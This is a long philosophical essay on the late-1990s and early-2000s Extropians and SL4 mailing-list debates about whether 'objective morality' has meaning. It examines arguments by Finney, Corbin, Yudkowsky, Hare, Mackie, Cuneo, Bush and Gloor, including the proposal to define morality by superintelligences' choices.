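# Whether "objective morality" means anything: the debate on the early transhumanist and AI-risk mailing lists

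## The question and the mailing lists where it was argued

An objective morality would be a set of answers to questions of right and wrong that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. Philosophers have disputed for centuries whether one exists. Between 1997 and 2005, members of two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, took up the dispute. Some of them pressed the prior question of whether the phrase "objective morality" has enough content for the statement "there is an objective morality" to be true or false. Some of the people arguing hoped to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and they needed to decide what goals to give them.

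### The two lists

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992 to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. One of the founders, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, dates the list to the early 1990s. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the group as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks" who wanted to develop every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. According to a LessWrong post, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, about 2,000 authors wrote about 130,000 messages over roughly eight years.

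SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", came later and had a narrower focus. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000 and lists its subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human existence. A superintelligence, or "SI" on the lists, is a mind far more capable than any human. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says that the institute was founded in July of that year as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told Extropians readers in 2002 that SL4 preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Many people used both lists. SL4's chat page also notes a considerable overlap between the regulars of its chat room and those of the Extropy Institute's.

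Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in almost every round of the argument, at first as an independent writer on AI and by 2002 as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. Hal Finney, a programmer later known for his part in Bitcoin's early history, put the sceptical question most bluntly. Nick Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, signed his messages from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, and Dan Fabulich wrote from a Yale address. Lee Corbin and Lee Daniel Crocker, who are easy to mix up, argued in the same thread in 2002. Michael Roy Ames and Marc Geddes made their main contributions on SL4.

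### Why the answer mattered to them

List members used "singularity" for the point at which minds more intelligent than any human appear and begin to drive events. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks of September 1998 debating the idea with the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the word. Finney asked whether people could predict anything about such minds. He pointed out that a butterfly has only a crude model of humans, as large animals to avoid, but that the model works for the butterfly's purposes. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about their successors, and they would obviously want to foresee what those successors would value.

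Yudkowsky meant to build a superintelligence, partly to answer the moral question. In *Re: Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that if he had known, he would not have been building superintelligences to "clue me in". This plan depends on "objective morality" meaning something, because otherwise the machine would have nothing to find out.

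The question also affected how to design an AI's goals. Yudkowsky's design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, contained an "interim goal system" that treated "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" as the only two possibilities. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) objected that this left out a third possibility, that some goals have value only to the agent who holds them, which philosophers call agent-relative value. Later that year, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Objective morality* (1999) that an AI that can improve itself will examine its own design and must not conclude that "silly humans" have spoiled it. He called this the very first requirement for a stable self-improving AI.

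The disagreement about moral knowledge led to one about when a singularity should happen. Yudkowsky had argued that because nobody knows what the objective morality is, bringing about a singularity comes first. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, denied the premise. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people know even a few such truths, he argued, one of them may be that it is good for those now alive to survive. He felt "pretty sure" that waiting was right if postponing the singularity by a year would greatly raise everyone's chances of survival.

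### The threads, 1997 to 2005

The earliest of the main messages is *Ethics and Morality* (Yudkowsky 1997), posted to Extropians on 4 October 1997, though Yudkowsky said in it that he had expressed the same views the last time he left the list. He claimed that right and wrong are objective facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. He drew an analogy with physics, where quantum mechanics uses complex numbers even though nobody can picture a square with an area of minus one. In his view, evolved human intuitions about goodness deserve no more trust than evolved intuitions about number. He accepted the frightening implication that, for all anyone knows, liberty is the greatest evil. He also thought argument between the two camps was futile, but he continued to argue with the other side for years.

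The next large exchange began under the subject line "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" Bostrom posted his objection on 4 December 1998, and later that day Finney (1998) asked what could single out one way of ranking actions as the "absolute" one. Yudkowsky (1998) agreed with Finney's picture of a moral system as a procedure for ranking actions, and said he had thought of writing a small artificial-life program, HappyApplet, to put it into code. Two days later Fabulich (1998) challenged Yudkowsky over his admission that no experiment could test the value of any choice.

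The thread "Subjective Morality" took place in January 1999. James Ganong had written that rape, murder and genocide are wrong, that he could not point to a book that proves it, and that people must build a world where such things are wrong "because *we make it so*". On 11 January Yudkowsky replied with the three rules of what he called Externalism: morality is a reality external to its observers, nobody yet knows what it contains, and it is probably as strange as quantum physics. Several more posts followed the next evening, in under two and a half hours. Finney (1999) said the real question was whether "objective morality" had any meaning. Fabulich (1999), in *Re: Subjective Morality*, offered a definition. Crocker (1999), under the same subject line, remarked that "rational" and "utilitarian" are also value judgments, so recommending a rational morality does not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky,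 in *Re: Subjective Morality* (1999), then proposed defining the term by the choices a superintelligence would make.

Fabulich then criticized the goal system on 24 March. In April Yudkowsky opened a separate, restricted list for people working to bring about the singularity. Its charter, published in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), excluded "philosophy, ethics, and morality" and directed anyone who wanted to discuss them back to Extropians.

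The subject returned there in several threads in the last week of November 1999. The writer Damien Broderick told Yudkowsky that his search for an external morality rested on a simple error, like asking about "the ice-cream preferences of a dust cloud". In *Re: SOC: Tractatus Theopoliticus*, a member posting as Technotranscendence (1999) quoted the charge and quibbled with Broderick's claim that morality is a program for guiding social beings.

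Three years later Corbin restarted the argument by asking what people could mean when they call something "MORALLY WRONG". He thought they could mean, at most, that they disapprove of it, as do most societies they know and most people their listeners respect. On 21 November, in *Re: Absolute Right and Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked him why, in that case, the moral statement and the statement of disapproval seem so different to the people who make them. Corbin answered, in a passage Yudkowsky (2002) quoted in the same thread the next day, that the moral wording is an effort to speak "in the objective mode". The thread continued on Extropians into December, but on 23 November Ames (2002) also took the argument to SL4 in *Defining Right and Wrong*, which gave his own definition, with formulas. He thought Yudkowsky's account of what a "Friendly AI" (an AI that is safe and beneficial to people)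 would count as friendly was very complex, and he wanted a shorter statement that a wider audience could discuss.

*Geddes's final hurrah* (Geddes, 2005), a parting message posted to SL4 on 5 August 2005, ends the sequence. In it, Geddes claimed to give four proofs of objective morality and a fifth that combined them. One of them starts from the observation that even mathematicians choose lines of attack by judging their elegance. Geddes reasoned that harder problems need more such judgments, so intelligence past some level of IQ implies morality. But judging a proof elegant is different from judging an act right, and Geddes gave no argument to get from one to the other.

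### True, false, unknown or without content

People on the lists took four different positions on the statement "there is an objective morality". Yudkowsky in 1997 and Geddes in 2005 thought it was true. By January 1999 Yudkowsky's position was that nobody knows. When Ganong asked him how he knew that an objective morality exists, he replied that he did not know whether one does (quoted in Badger 1999, *Re: Subjective Morality*), although his first rule of Externalism reads like a flat assertion that one does. Broderick came closest in these threads to holding that the statement is false. Finney suspected that it had no content.

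The last two verdicts sound alike but differ. Suppose someone says there's a spare key under the mat, and you lift the mat and find bare concrete. The statement is false and its denial is true, which you could discover because you knew what a key under the mat would look like. Now suppose the person says there's a spare blick under the mat, but can't tell you what a blick is, what it is for, or how to recognise one. If you find a dead leaf there, you haven't shown the statement to be false, since for all you know the leaf is a blick. You also can't truthfully say that there is no blick there, because the denial of an empty statement is empty too.

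Anyone who thinks "objective morality" is meaningless therefore cannot consistently say that objective morality does not exist, or even that it is unlikely to exist, because only a definite claim can have a probability. Saying that nobody knows whether it exists also assumes that the phrase means something, so Yudkowsky had to answer Finney before he could rely on his agnosticism.

A contradiction such as "There is a round square in the drawer" is false rather than meaningless, because people understand "round" and "square" well enough to see that nothing could be both. The claim that Broderick's dust cloud likes vanilla may be false, or it may make no sense to talk about the cloud's preferences.

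Philosophers have names for views close to these. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes to them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Debate morality is objective* illustrates this independence with the fact that its author has arms, which is true whatever anyone thinks. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meaningful and that people who make them are trying to state truths of this kind, but that none of these claims is true. On this view, saying that murder is wrong is like saying that a witch soured the milk. Emotivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes rather than state facts, so saying "stealing is wrong" is much like booing at stealing.

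Crocker (2002), in *Re: Absolute Right and Wrong*, identified Corbin's position with that of A. J. Ayer, the British philosopher best known for emotivism, but the match is not exact. Emotivism treats a moral judgment as an expression of feeling, like a boo, which is neither true nor false. Corbin's paraphrase, "I disapprove, and so do most societies", is a report, and it is false if most societies approve. He therefore allowed ordinary moral sentences a modest factual content but rejected anything beyond it.

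### Five things "objective" can mean

Much of the cross-talk came from the adjective. In these debates a morality could count as objective because:

- its answers do not depend on anyone's opinion of them, which was Yudkowsky's claim in 1997;
- it gives the same answer to everyone who asks, the contrast with Fabulich's "subjective" morality, whose answer depends on who asks;
- it binds people whatever they happen to want;
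- any sufficiently able reasoner would discover it, which is the hope behind consulting superintelligences;
- it is part of the physical world, as mass and charge are.

A person can hold some of these and deny others. If someone believes that God's will makes acts right, her morality is the same for every asker and binds the unwilling, but it rests on God's attitude. In 1997 Yudkowsky advised asking religious friends whether God could make the Holocaust good by decree. Those who say no are now treating morality as independent of all opinion, including God's. Food allergies show the reverse combination. Whether peanuts are safe to eat depends on who is asking, but nobody's opinion changes the answer for anyone. A morality in which each parent owes most to his or her own children would work the same way, since two parents at the same fire should save different children.

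A fact can also be discoverable without being independent of what people think. A pollster can find out which flavour of ice cream most Danes prefer, though that fact consists only of preferences. Conversely, a moral truth that doesn't depend on opinion might be impossible to discover. Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that the human mind was probably incapable of finding the moral truth, and every other mind might be too. Ganong saw that a claim can be correct and still lack binding force when he mentioned economic analyses that show murder and rape to be inefficient. The analyses may be correct, but he asked what the odds were that a murderer would be moved by them.

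The physical sense also led to disputes. When a member of the "absolute morality" thread spoke of placing the good in the object, Rob Harris protested that "good" is a human concept and needs a human observer. Technotranscendence (1999), in *Re: absolute morality*, answered that followers of the novelist Ayn Rand have a separate word, "intrinsicist", for such theories. In a 2002 message that Ames copied to SL4, Yudkowsky wrote that numbers are not physical substances, but that he would not call 2 + 2 = 4 subjective. Disapproval, by contrast, is presumably a physical state of somebody's brain, yet it is still an opinion. Ames's own definition combined two of the senses. He held that rightness exists only in the minds of sentient beings, and also that opinions have no bearing on how right an action is. These claims are compatible, just as checkmate needs players even though their opinions do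 not decide whether the king can escape.

The other adjectives used on the lists partly overlap with these senses. Yudkowsky's word, "external", stresses independence from opinion, while "universal" suggests that the answer is the same for everyone who asks. "Absolute" is the loosest. Finney asked about "absolute morality" in December 1998 and "objective morality" five weeks later, apparently meaning the same thing, and Ames called his scale of rightness absolute even though no being with limited knowledge could see more than part of it.

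## The case that the phrase is empty

The case against the phrase rests on three short messages to Extropians, two from Finney and one from Corbin. In each, the writer asked what the words mean and admitted that he could not work it out. Neither man set out a formal argument, but one is easy to construct from each message, and the three arguments don't all prove the same thing.

### Finney's circle

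In January 1999 Yudkowsky summed up his opponents as people who think that if there were an objective morality, they would have found it by now. Finney (1999) answered that this was not his complaint. He did not know a definition of the term that avoids circularity, and he gave a pair of definitions to show the problem. The argument behind them runs:

1. Objective morality is a system for telling which actions are moral.
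2. "Moral" is the quality of actions in keeping with objective morality.
3. Nobody can explain either term without using the other.
4. So "objective morality" has no meaning.

The first two lines are Finney's own. He presented the third only as something he did not know how to do, and he phrased the fourth as a question.

Together, the two definitions exclude nothing. Substituting one into the other makes objective morality a system for telling which actions are in keeping with that same system. The rule "always take the left-hand door" meets this description, because it tells you which actions are in keeping with it. The Ten Commandments also meet it, as does a code that reverses every one of them.

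Still, a word can have meaning even if its definitions are circular. A dictionary may define "left" and "right" as opposites of each other, but children learn both words anyway because someone shows them which hand is which. Premise 3 therefore has to rule out examples as well as definitions. Bostrom's example of torturing innocent people for a little fun looks like a good way to teach someone the word "wrong". But Finney could agree that this is a clear case of what people call wrong and still not know what "objective" adds.

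Fabulich sent him a definition less than an hour and a half later. It starts from what Fabulich called the moral question, "What should everyone do?" A moral code is a system for telling people which actions they should do. The code is subjective if its answer depends on who asks, and objective if it does not. This explains "moral" without using the word itself, so whether the definition is still circular depends on what "should" means.

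If "should" means "morally should", the definition is circular again. Perhaps it is the "should" in "you should take the 8.15 if you want to be there by nine". The meaning there is clear: the 8.15 will get you there by nine and the later trains won't. But this sense needs a goal, and Fabulich's question has none. Once somebody supplies one ("What should everyone do to keep the most people alive?"), the dispute moves to why it should be that goal. Another sense needs no goal and is broader than morality, as in "you should believe what the evidence supports". A definition of morality that uses this sense is not circular, but it helps only people who already understand it, and Finney could ask what makes an action one that a person should do even without a goal.

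Fabulich's definition also admits too many systems, a defect separate from the problem with "should". "Everyone should lie on Tuesdays" answers his question, and the answer is the same whoever asks, so taken literally the definition makes it an objective morality. The same is true of "everyone should do whatever Dan Fabulich fancies today" and countless others. Fabulich surely meant a system that answers the question correctly, but then he still has to say what makes one answer correct, which Finney had asked five weeks earlier.

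### Infinitely many rankings

Finney (1998) had begun with an artificial-life creature, a simulated animal that faces a situation, has several possible actions and picks one by an algorithm. He took a moral system to be a way of ranking actions from best to worst in every possible situation. He knew that this was broad. It covers the conventional moralities, but it also lets in systems that most people would call immoral, and even inconsistent ones. His question then gives this argument:

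1. A moral system is an algorithm that takes a situation and a list of actions and returns the actions in order.
2. There are infinitely many computer programs, so there are potentially infinitely many moral systems.
3. Nobody has said what would make one of them, or a few, the "absolute" one.
4. So "absolute morality" does not pick anything out.

Finney wrote that he couldn't "get a grip on" the concept and asked whether there was really such a thing, but here too he did not conclude that the phrase was empty.

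Finney's complaint is that nobody has said what would make one of the many possible moralities the objective one. Even a very simple creature has many to choose from. If it can meet ten different situations, with three actions open to it in each, it can rank the actions in six ways per situation, which gives 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, complete moral systems. A description can pick out one possibility among that many if we know what the thing described has to do. There are billions of possible phone numbers, but "my sister's phone number" picks out one of them because we know that dialing her number makes her phone ring.

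It is hard to see what could make one system the absolute one. Defining it as the system that ranks actions by how good they really are reuses the unexplained word. A definition without moral words, such as "the shortest program", does pick out a system but gives no reason to treat it as a morality. A character in Yudkowsky's later dialogue *Is Morality Given?* raises this difficulty. If all humanity could be mistaken in thinking murder wrong, the character asks, how would that differ from finding a stone tablet that reads "Thou Shalt Murder", with no known justification attached?

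Billy Brown, writing on Extropians in January 1999, described the same problem as one of choosing axioms. He doubted that even a majority of the list would agree on any axioms except the most general statements. At best, he thought, they might end up with half a dozen systems that had similar basic tenets but very different conclusions.

Someone who skips Finney's question can prove far too easily that objective morality exists, as Geddes did in his farewell to SL4. In one of his proofs, he argued that an intelligent mind must connect its predictions to its choices, that the connection needs ordered rules rather than random ones, and that such rules "would constitute an objective morality". But every program that ranks actions, such as a chess program, connects predictions to choices by ordered rules, whatever it ranks highest. Geddes had shown at most that an intelligent mind contains some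 ranking, which Finney had already taken for granted.

### The analogy with reality

Yudkowsky answered Finney's December message within two hours. He explained by analogy how something could single out one morality as objective, though he did not claim to know whether such a morality exists. The simulated creature, he argued, also has to choose among endlessly many possible descriptions of its world. The true description might be the one that fits the creature's perceptions, but perceptions are often wrong. He asked what makes one Turing machine (an idealised computer, standing here for a possible world) "real" and the others not, and how anyone can believe anything if every statement needs another to prove it. He had no answers, and he could see no good reason why either an objective morality or an objective reality should exist. He hoped that a sensible explanation of both existed at a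 level from which humans look like goldfish.

If the comparison with "objective reality" works, it shows that Finney's demand is too strong. Nobody can say without going in a circle what makes one description of the world the real one, yet almost everyone thinks that "objective reality" means something. So the lack of such an account can't be enough to make a phrase empty. This is a fair point against premise 3 of Finney's circle, which treats the failure to define a term as enough to make it empty. But showing that two phrases are equally hard to define doesn't explain what either one means.

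The next month Yudkowsky made a bolder claim: any argument against objective morality also applies to objective reality. He was replying to a list member who had mentioned the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to eat from. Yudkowsky answered that if disagreement shows that nobody is right, then there was no fact about whether the Sun goes round the Earth while Galileo and the Church disagreed about it. His reply refutes the argument from disagreement but not every other argument against objective morality, and the analogy is weakest for arguments about prediction and perception.

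Crocker gave the relevant examples on 12 January, although he was hoping to find an objective morality. A farmer plants crops because he is confident that the Sun will rise. A patient treats an infection with antibiotics, not leeches. Drivers don't fill their tanks with milk, and anyone with a false theory of combustion finds out when the car stops. Perceptions do go wrong, as Yudkowsky said, but people correct them with other perceptions. A stick looks bent in water, for example, but you can check by running your hand along it, and you don't choose what your hand feels.

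Rankings of actions don't meet this kind of resistance. One person may rank an act first and another rank it last, yet both may agree about everything that will happen if someone does it, so the result surprises neither of them. Yudkowsky had already admitted that no experiment could test the value of a choice, but in his statement of Externalism he still claimed that there is "no ontological distinction" between the mass of a particle and what he should do now. Even if that is so, an experiment can measure the particle's mass. Crocker was ready to bet his life that other intelligent beings would reach his physical conclusions, but he said he did not yet have that confidence about moral ones.

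A defender of the analogy can compare morality with something more like it than the physical world. In *The Normative Web* (2007), the philosopher Terence Cuneo compared moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what it is justified or irrational to believe. He argued that if moral facts don't exist, then epistemic facts don't exist either. But epistemic facts do exist, so moral facts exist, and if they exist, moral realism is true. He supported the first premise by reviewing the common objections to moral facts, which are that they bind people regardless of what those people want, fit badly into a scientific picture of the world, explain little, and are the subject of endless disagreement. Cuneo held that epistemic facts have the same features, and that anyone who gives them up too has no reason to believe anything, including that there are no such facts.

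Cuneo was arguing against people who understand moral claims and think them false. A realist can use his argument against Finney by changing "don't exist" to "make no sense". If it makes no sense to talk about what people should do regardless of what they want, it should make no more sense to talk about what they should believe regardless of what they want. Sceptics seem to talk that way when they complain that somebody believes something without evidence.

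James Lenman, reviewing *The Normative Web*, distinguished reasons for belief from reasons for action. When people call A a reason to believe B, they often mean only that A raises the probability of B, given the background evidence. Smoke raises the probability of fire because of how the two are connected in nature, and no norm is involved. Lenman argued that there is nothing like this for actions, because there can't be evidence for an intention.

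Finney accepted that people also think they ought to believe what is probable, and that this goes beyond description. He traced it to an interest everyone shares in getting things right. He imagined a book of accurate facts about catching fish. Highly intelligent cows would admire the research but have little practical use for it, while highly intelligent seals would treat the same facts as guidance. Humans use evidence as guidance in the same way. Finney could therefore talk meaningfully about what people should believe without accepting a "should" that holds regardless of anyone's interests.

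Chris Heathwood, another critic of Cuneo, also argued that the two kinds of fact differ, since philosophers can reduce epistemic facts to descriptive ones but cannot do the same for moral facts. Realists therefore seem to have to give up either Cuneo's argument or their best argument against reducing morality. Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou have since denied, in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, that realists face that choice. Though the dispute continues, Heathwood and Lenman both challenge the step that the realist needs against Finney.

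### Corbin's demand for a translation

Corbin came to the problem from ordinary moral talk. Yudkowsky had told him that he merely disapproves of cauliflower, whereas murder seems to him wrong whatever he might come to feel about it. Corbin (2002) granted that this did distinguish how Yudkowsky used the two expressions. Then he asked him to say "X is wrong" in different words. That was where he himself always came up against "a brick wall". He saw one organism, Eliezer, holding forth on the nature of the universe, and he searched its sentences for the things they referred to. "Neutrons participate in nuclear fission" gave him no trouble. With sentences about wrongness he could find nothing as definite as "the speaker disapproves of X". As an argument:

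1. If a sentence states something definite, somebody can say the same thing in other words.
2. The only definite paraphrase of "X is wrong" is "the speaker disapproves of X".
3. So "X is wrong" states nothing definite beyond the speaker's disapproval.

This conclusion is milder than Finney's, because Corbin accepted that moral sentences have a meaning and rejected only the further meaning they were supposed to have.

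The opening premise is demanding, since even words like "if" and "now" are hard to define in other words. A physicist can explain "neutron" up to a point, but eventually she has to point to an instrument. Corbin's search for referents suggests that he really wanted something to point to, which is a more reasonable demand. But no instrument detects the number two, and he would hardly have interpreted "2 + 2 = 4" as a statement of the speaker's approval. Some realists reply that "wrong" is a primitive concept, one that people understand although nobody can define it in other terms.

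Corbin's own paraphrase isn't as definite as he supposed, either. Disapproving of something is more than disliking it, since a man can dislike his neighbour's singing without disapproving of it. The natural explanation is that to disapprove, he would also have to think the singing wrong, but then Corbin's translation contains the word he wanted to translate. Corbin could instead describe disapproval through behaviour, as a readiness to forbid or punish, but he ruled this out when he wrote that he disapproves of people being unhappy and wouldn't support a law against it.

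His argument about cauliflower was better. He rewrote Yudkowsky's distaste as "Eliezer (now) disapproves of Eliezer now ingesting cauliflower", and compared it with his own disapproval of anyone ever having a stomach ache. Disapproval can therefore cover one person at one moment, or everyone at all times. Suppose a man's present disapproval of murder covers a future in which he has come to enjoy it. He will say that murder would still be wrong then, and nobody needs an objective fact to explain why he says so. Yudkowsky's contrast is therefore weaker evidence for objective wrongness than it looks.

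Wide disapproval doesn't explain disagreement, though. If Ann reports that she disapproves of hunting, and Bob reports that he doesn't, both reports can be true. Yet Ann and Bob will think they have contradicted each other.

### Hare's two worlds

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that disagreement did not help the objectivist. J. L. Mackie, a critic, reports his argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). The objectivist insists that when two people differ over whether an act is wrong, one of them must be mistaken. Hare answered that to call a moral judgment mistaken is only to negate it, and a subjectivist negates judgments too. Hare could say this because he did not treat moral judgments as reports about the speaker. Corbin did treat them that way, so he could not give the same answer, because Ann's report about herself does not negate Bob's report about himself.

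Hare said that he did not understand what people mean by "the objectivity of values" and had never met anyone who did. His best-known argument for this is in *Nothing Matters* (1972), where he described a cheerful young guest in his house who suddenly began chain-smoking and sat through meals in silence because he had become convinced that nothing matters. Hare got him to admit that he was concerned about many things. Hare held that people who say something matters are expressing concern about it, so a person who is concerned about many things can't sincerely say that nothing matters.

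The thought experiment asks the reader to imagine one world with objective values built into its fabric and another in which those values have been annihilated. In both worlds people go on being concerned about the same things, comforting the same children and locking up the same thieves. Hare asked what the difference between the two worlds was, and thought the only possible answer was "None whatever". This goes further than Finney's question of what could single out one ranking as the absolute one, because Hare supposed that something had done so and asked what would be lost if it were removed.

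Mackie did not believe in objective values, but he thought Hare was wrong to dismiss the question. He agreed that people's concern could continue in the same way in both worlds, but argued that the worlds would still differ, because in one of them something validates some of that concern. He compared Hare's reasoning to the claim that a world of material things is no different from a world that contains only minds and their ideas, because people could have the same experiences in both. Few philosophers now accept that claim. It relies on something like the verification principle, the rule that a non-logical statement is meaningful only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* has a section on the traces of positivism, the movement behind that rule, in Hare's views on ethics and religion.

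"Validates" won't satisfy anyone who shares Finney's worry, because it is another word of the kind he wanted explained. Mackie's other reply is better. Hare had considered only people who already have their concerns, and Mackie asked how people might acquire new ones. If objective values existed, a person could acquire a concern merely by finding something out, whereas without them a new concern has to be a new development in the person's feelings.

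Hare could stipulate that people in the two worlds also came by their concerns in the same way, but the worlds would still differ. If people's concerns respond to objective values, then different values would have led to different concerns. In the world without objective values, concerns can't depend on them in this way. Similarly, a working clock and a clock stopped at twelve show the same time at noon, but they would have shown different times an hour earlier.

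This reply is open only to someone who thinks that values can affect what people believe or feel, which many realists deny. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not part of the world that science studies, and Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, points out that such facts have no effect on the world of experience. Hayward argues from this, on moral grounds, that nobody should make all their moral commitments depend on whether such facts exist. The lack of effects also brings back Hare's question, because everyone's concerns would then have been the same whatever the values were, so the stopped clock is the better model of both worlds.

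Mackie suspected Hare really meant that he could not clearly imagine a world with values built into it. Mackie had the same difficulty, and he took it as a fairly strong reason to think that objective values don't exist, but not that the question is unreal. Philosophers still disagree about the language. Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?* is inclined to side with Hare, on the ground that it is hard to see how a thing can matter without mattering to someone. But it also asks whether there is really no difference between "this is important" and "I find this important".

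### Bush and Gloor on non-natural facts

Present-day defenders of the claim that the phrase is empty mostly aim it at non-naturalism. Lance Bush, who studies whether people without philosophical training are moral realists, argued in the discussion that followed *Debate morality is objective* that every version of moral realism is trivial, false or unintelligible. Naturalists identify moral facts with ordinary facts, such as facts about what raises or lowers wellbeing. Bush already agrees that there are facts about wellbeing, and he can't see what changes when somebody calls them moral. He compared this with defining "God" as the chair in front of you and then announcing that God exists. Non-naturalists claim something more, since they believe in reasons that apply to people whatever their desires. But Bush thinks this idea may be unintelligible, and he has found no defender of it who can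 explain satisfactorily what it means.

Bush put his confidence in anti-realism above 99 per cent. A meaningless statement has no probability, so the figure has to express his near certainty that every version of realism is meaningless, false or trivial. Another participant asked whether he could be so sure if some naturalist versions might be true but trivial. Bush's pragmatism partly answers this, because it holds that an account's triviality can count towards its being false, but many people would still call a trivial truth true.

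His failure to understand non-naturalists is weak evidence on its own, since most people don't understand what physicists mean by "spin" either. But a physics student can work through problems about spin and find out which of her answers are wrong. Lukas Gloor, who wrote a nine-post series against moral realism, asks what the equivalent would be for non-natural reasons.

Gloor's main target is irreducible normativity, the idea that there are facts about what people have reason to do which go beyond their desires and ideals and can't be restated in other terms. In *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, Gloor (2020) says he has already argued that this "probably isn't a meaningful concept". The argument uses an invented notion, the "super-reason". Super-reasons are real properties, independent of anyone's mind, that make some actions things people ought to do. Nobody knows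 anything more about them, so for all anyone can tell, everyone has a super-reason to clap three times every Friday. Gloor thinks a concept with so little content gives no guidance.

Realists protest that their concept has more content than that, and they cite examples such as the reason everyone has to avoid agony. Gloor answers that they choose examples nobody disputes. An anti-realist who cares about agony accepts them too. The realist still has to say how the concept extends to cases where people disagree, and a list of agreed cases doesn't show that. Finney's selection question therefore remains in a narrower form, because even if everyone ranks needless agony at the bottom, infinitely many rankings are left that differ about everything else.

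Gloor raised this objection in the comments on *Universal Objective Meaning*, a forum post whose author wanted people to search for a purpose that is objectively right for everyone. Gloor asked how anyone would know they had found it. If nobody knew either what the concept contained or how to test an answer, he could not see how the words had a definite meaning, as opposed to pointing at a feeling. The author admitted to knowing neither, but replied that the concept was specific enough because whatever fulfilled it would be literally good and right, and so highly relevant to how people live.

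People sometimes succeed in finding a thing they could at first describe only by its role. Doctors looked for the cause of cholera before they knew what it was, but they could describe it in other terms, as something whose removal would stop people falling ill. The post describes its unknown purpose as whatever is good and right, which is circular in the way Finney pointed out.

Gloor does not go as far as Bush. He thinks some non-naturalist views are merely under-defined, and others are so close to naturalism that people may as well argue about naturalism instead. An under-defined phrase can still have clear cases with a large disputed area around them, and someone may yet supply the missing test, so the phrase isn't empty. Yudkowsky had tried to supply a test on the evening Finney described the circle, by proposing that objective morality is "the set of choices made by an SI".

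## Defining objective morality as what superintelligences would choose

Yudkowsky proposed this definition to Finney on 12 January 1999. He expected that superintelligences would all make the same choice, or would at least rule out some choices "as being objectively wrong". He wrote that Singularitarianism was all about making "more intelligent decisions through a proxy".

The definition breaks Finney's circle, because "superintelligence" can be explained without moral words. It also picks out one of his infinitely many rankings, the one that superintelligences act on. Someone who built a few superintelligences could work out that ranking by observing what they did.

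Taken literally, though, the definition needs two repairs. No superintelligence existed in 1999, so none had made any choices, and Yudkowsky must have meant the choices they would make. The choices also have to suit the person asking. A beginner who copies a grandmaster's queen sacrifice may lose the game, and an act that is wise for a superintelligence may likewise be a disaster for the person asking. The word "proxy" suggests defining morality by what superintelligences would choose on that person's behalf.

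Yudkowsky had explained the phrase differently the day before, when he told Keith Elis, another list member, that by "objective morality" he meant an unknown physical object that corresponds roughly to people's goals and motivates superintelligences. For all anyone knew, it could be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". This account also uses no moral words, but a thing can motivate a mind without giving it any good reason to act. Lamps motivate moths, for example, but it doesn't follow that moths ought to fly into them. The description may also fit too many objects, because every superintelligence will presumably contain some part that stores its goals and moves it to act. Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind a single object outside all superintelligences that they would discover, but his description doesn't specify this.

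### Making an act right, or finding out that it is

The two accounts differ on whether objective morality exists before superintelligences do. It does if it is something they respond to, but not if it is the set of choices they make. Even the answer to Finney is ambiguous on this point, since a mind that rules out a choice "as being objectively wrong" seems to have learned something about the choice.

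The definition has two readings. On the constitutive reading, superintelligences make an act right by choosing it, much as parents make "Alice" their daughter's name by choosing it. The superintelligences can't get the answer wrong, because there is no answer until they choose. On the evidential reading, their choice is evidence that the act is right, as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence of an illness the patient already had.

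The constitutive reading gives the phrase a meaning that Finney could understand, but that meaning has no evident authority. Suppose superintelligences would all choose to turn the Earth into paperclips. That would then be the right thing to do by definition, but a person who prefers the Earth as it is could accept the definition and still see no reason to help. Defining the absolute morality as the shortest program had the same defect. People take advice from those who are cleverer than they are on subjects where the adviser is more likely to be right. This makes great intelligence look like a better credential than brevity, but under this definition there is nothing for the adviser to be right about.

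Yudkowsky was nevertheless ready to defer to superintelligences. He wrote to Elis that if it came down to "Us or Them", mortals or superintelligences, he was with Them, and that he didn't expect preferential treatment in return. This is hard to understand unless he thought they would know something that mortals didn't.

The constitutive reading also has trouble if superintelligences disagree. Suppose three of them consider whether you should keep a promise to a friend, break it, or ask the friend to release you from it. Two would have you keep it and one would have you ask. None favours breaking it, so breaking it is wrong, but the definition doesn't choose between the other two options. Yudkowsky had this fallback in mind when he said that at least some choices would be ruled out. But adding another superintelligence can shorten the list of excluded acts and never lengthen it, since the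 newcomer may choose something the others rejected. If the definition covers every superintelligence that could exist, and one could exist whose only aim is to have people break promises, then breaking promises is no longer excluded. The same reasoning could remove every other exclusion. If the definition covers only the superintelligences that somebody builds, then an act can be wrong merely because nobody built one that favours it.

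The evidential reading, which treats superintelligences' choices as evidence of what is right, restores the authority of those choices. If superintelligences are better than people at finding out what is right, people have the same reason to listen to them as to any expert. But then "right" has to mean something other than "chosen by superintelligences", which leaves Finney's question of what it means unanswered.

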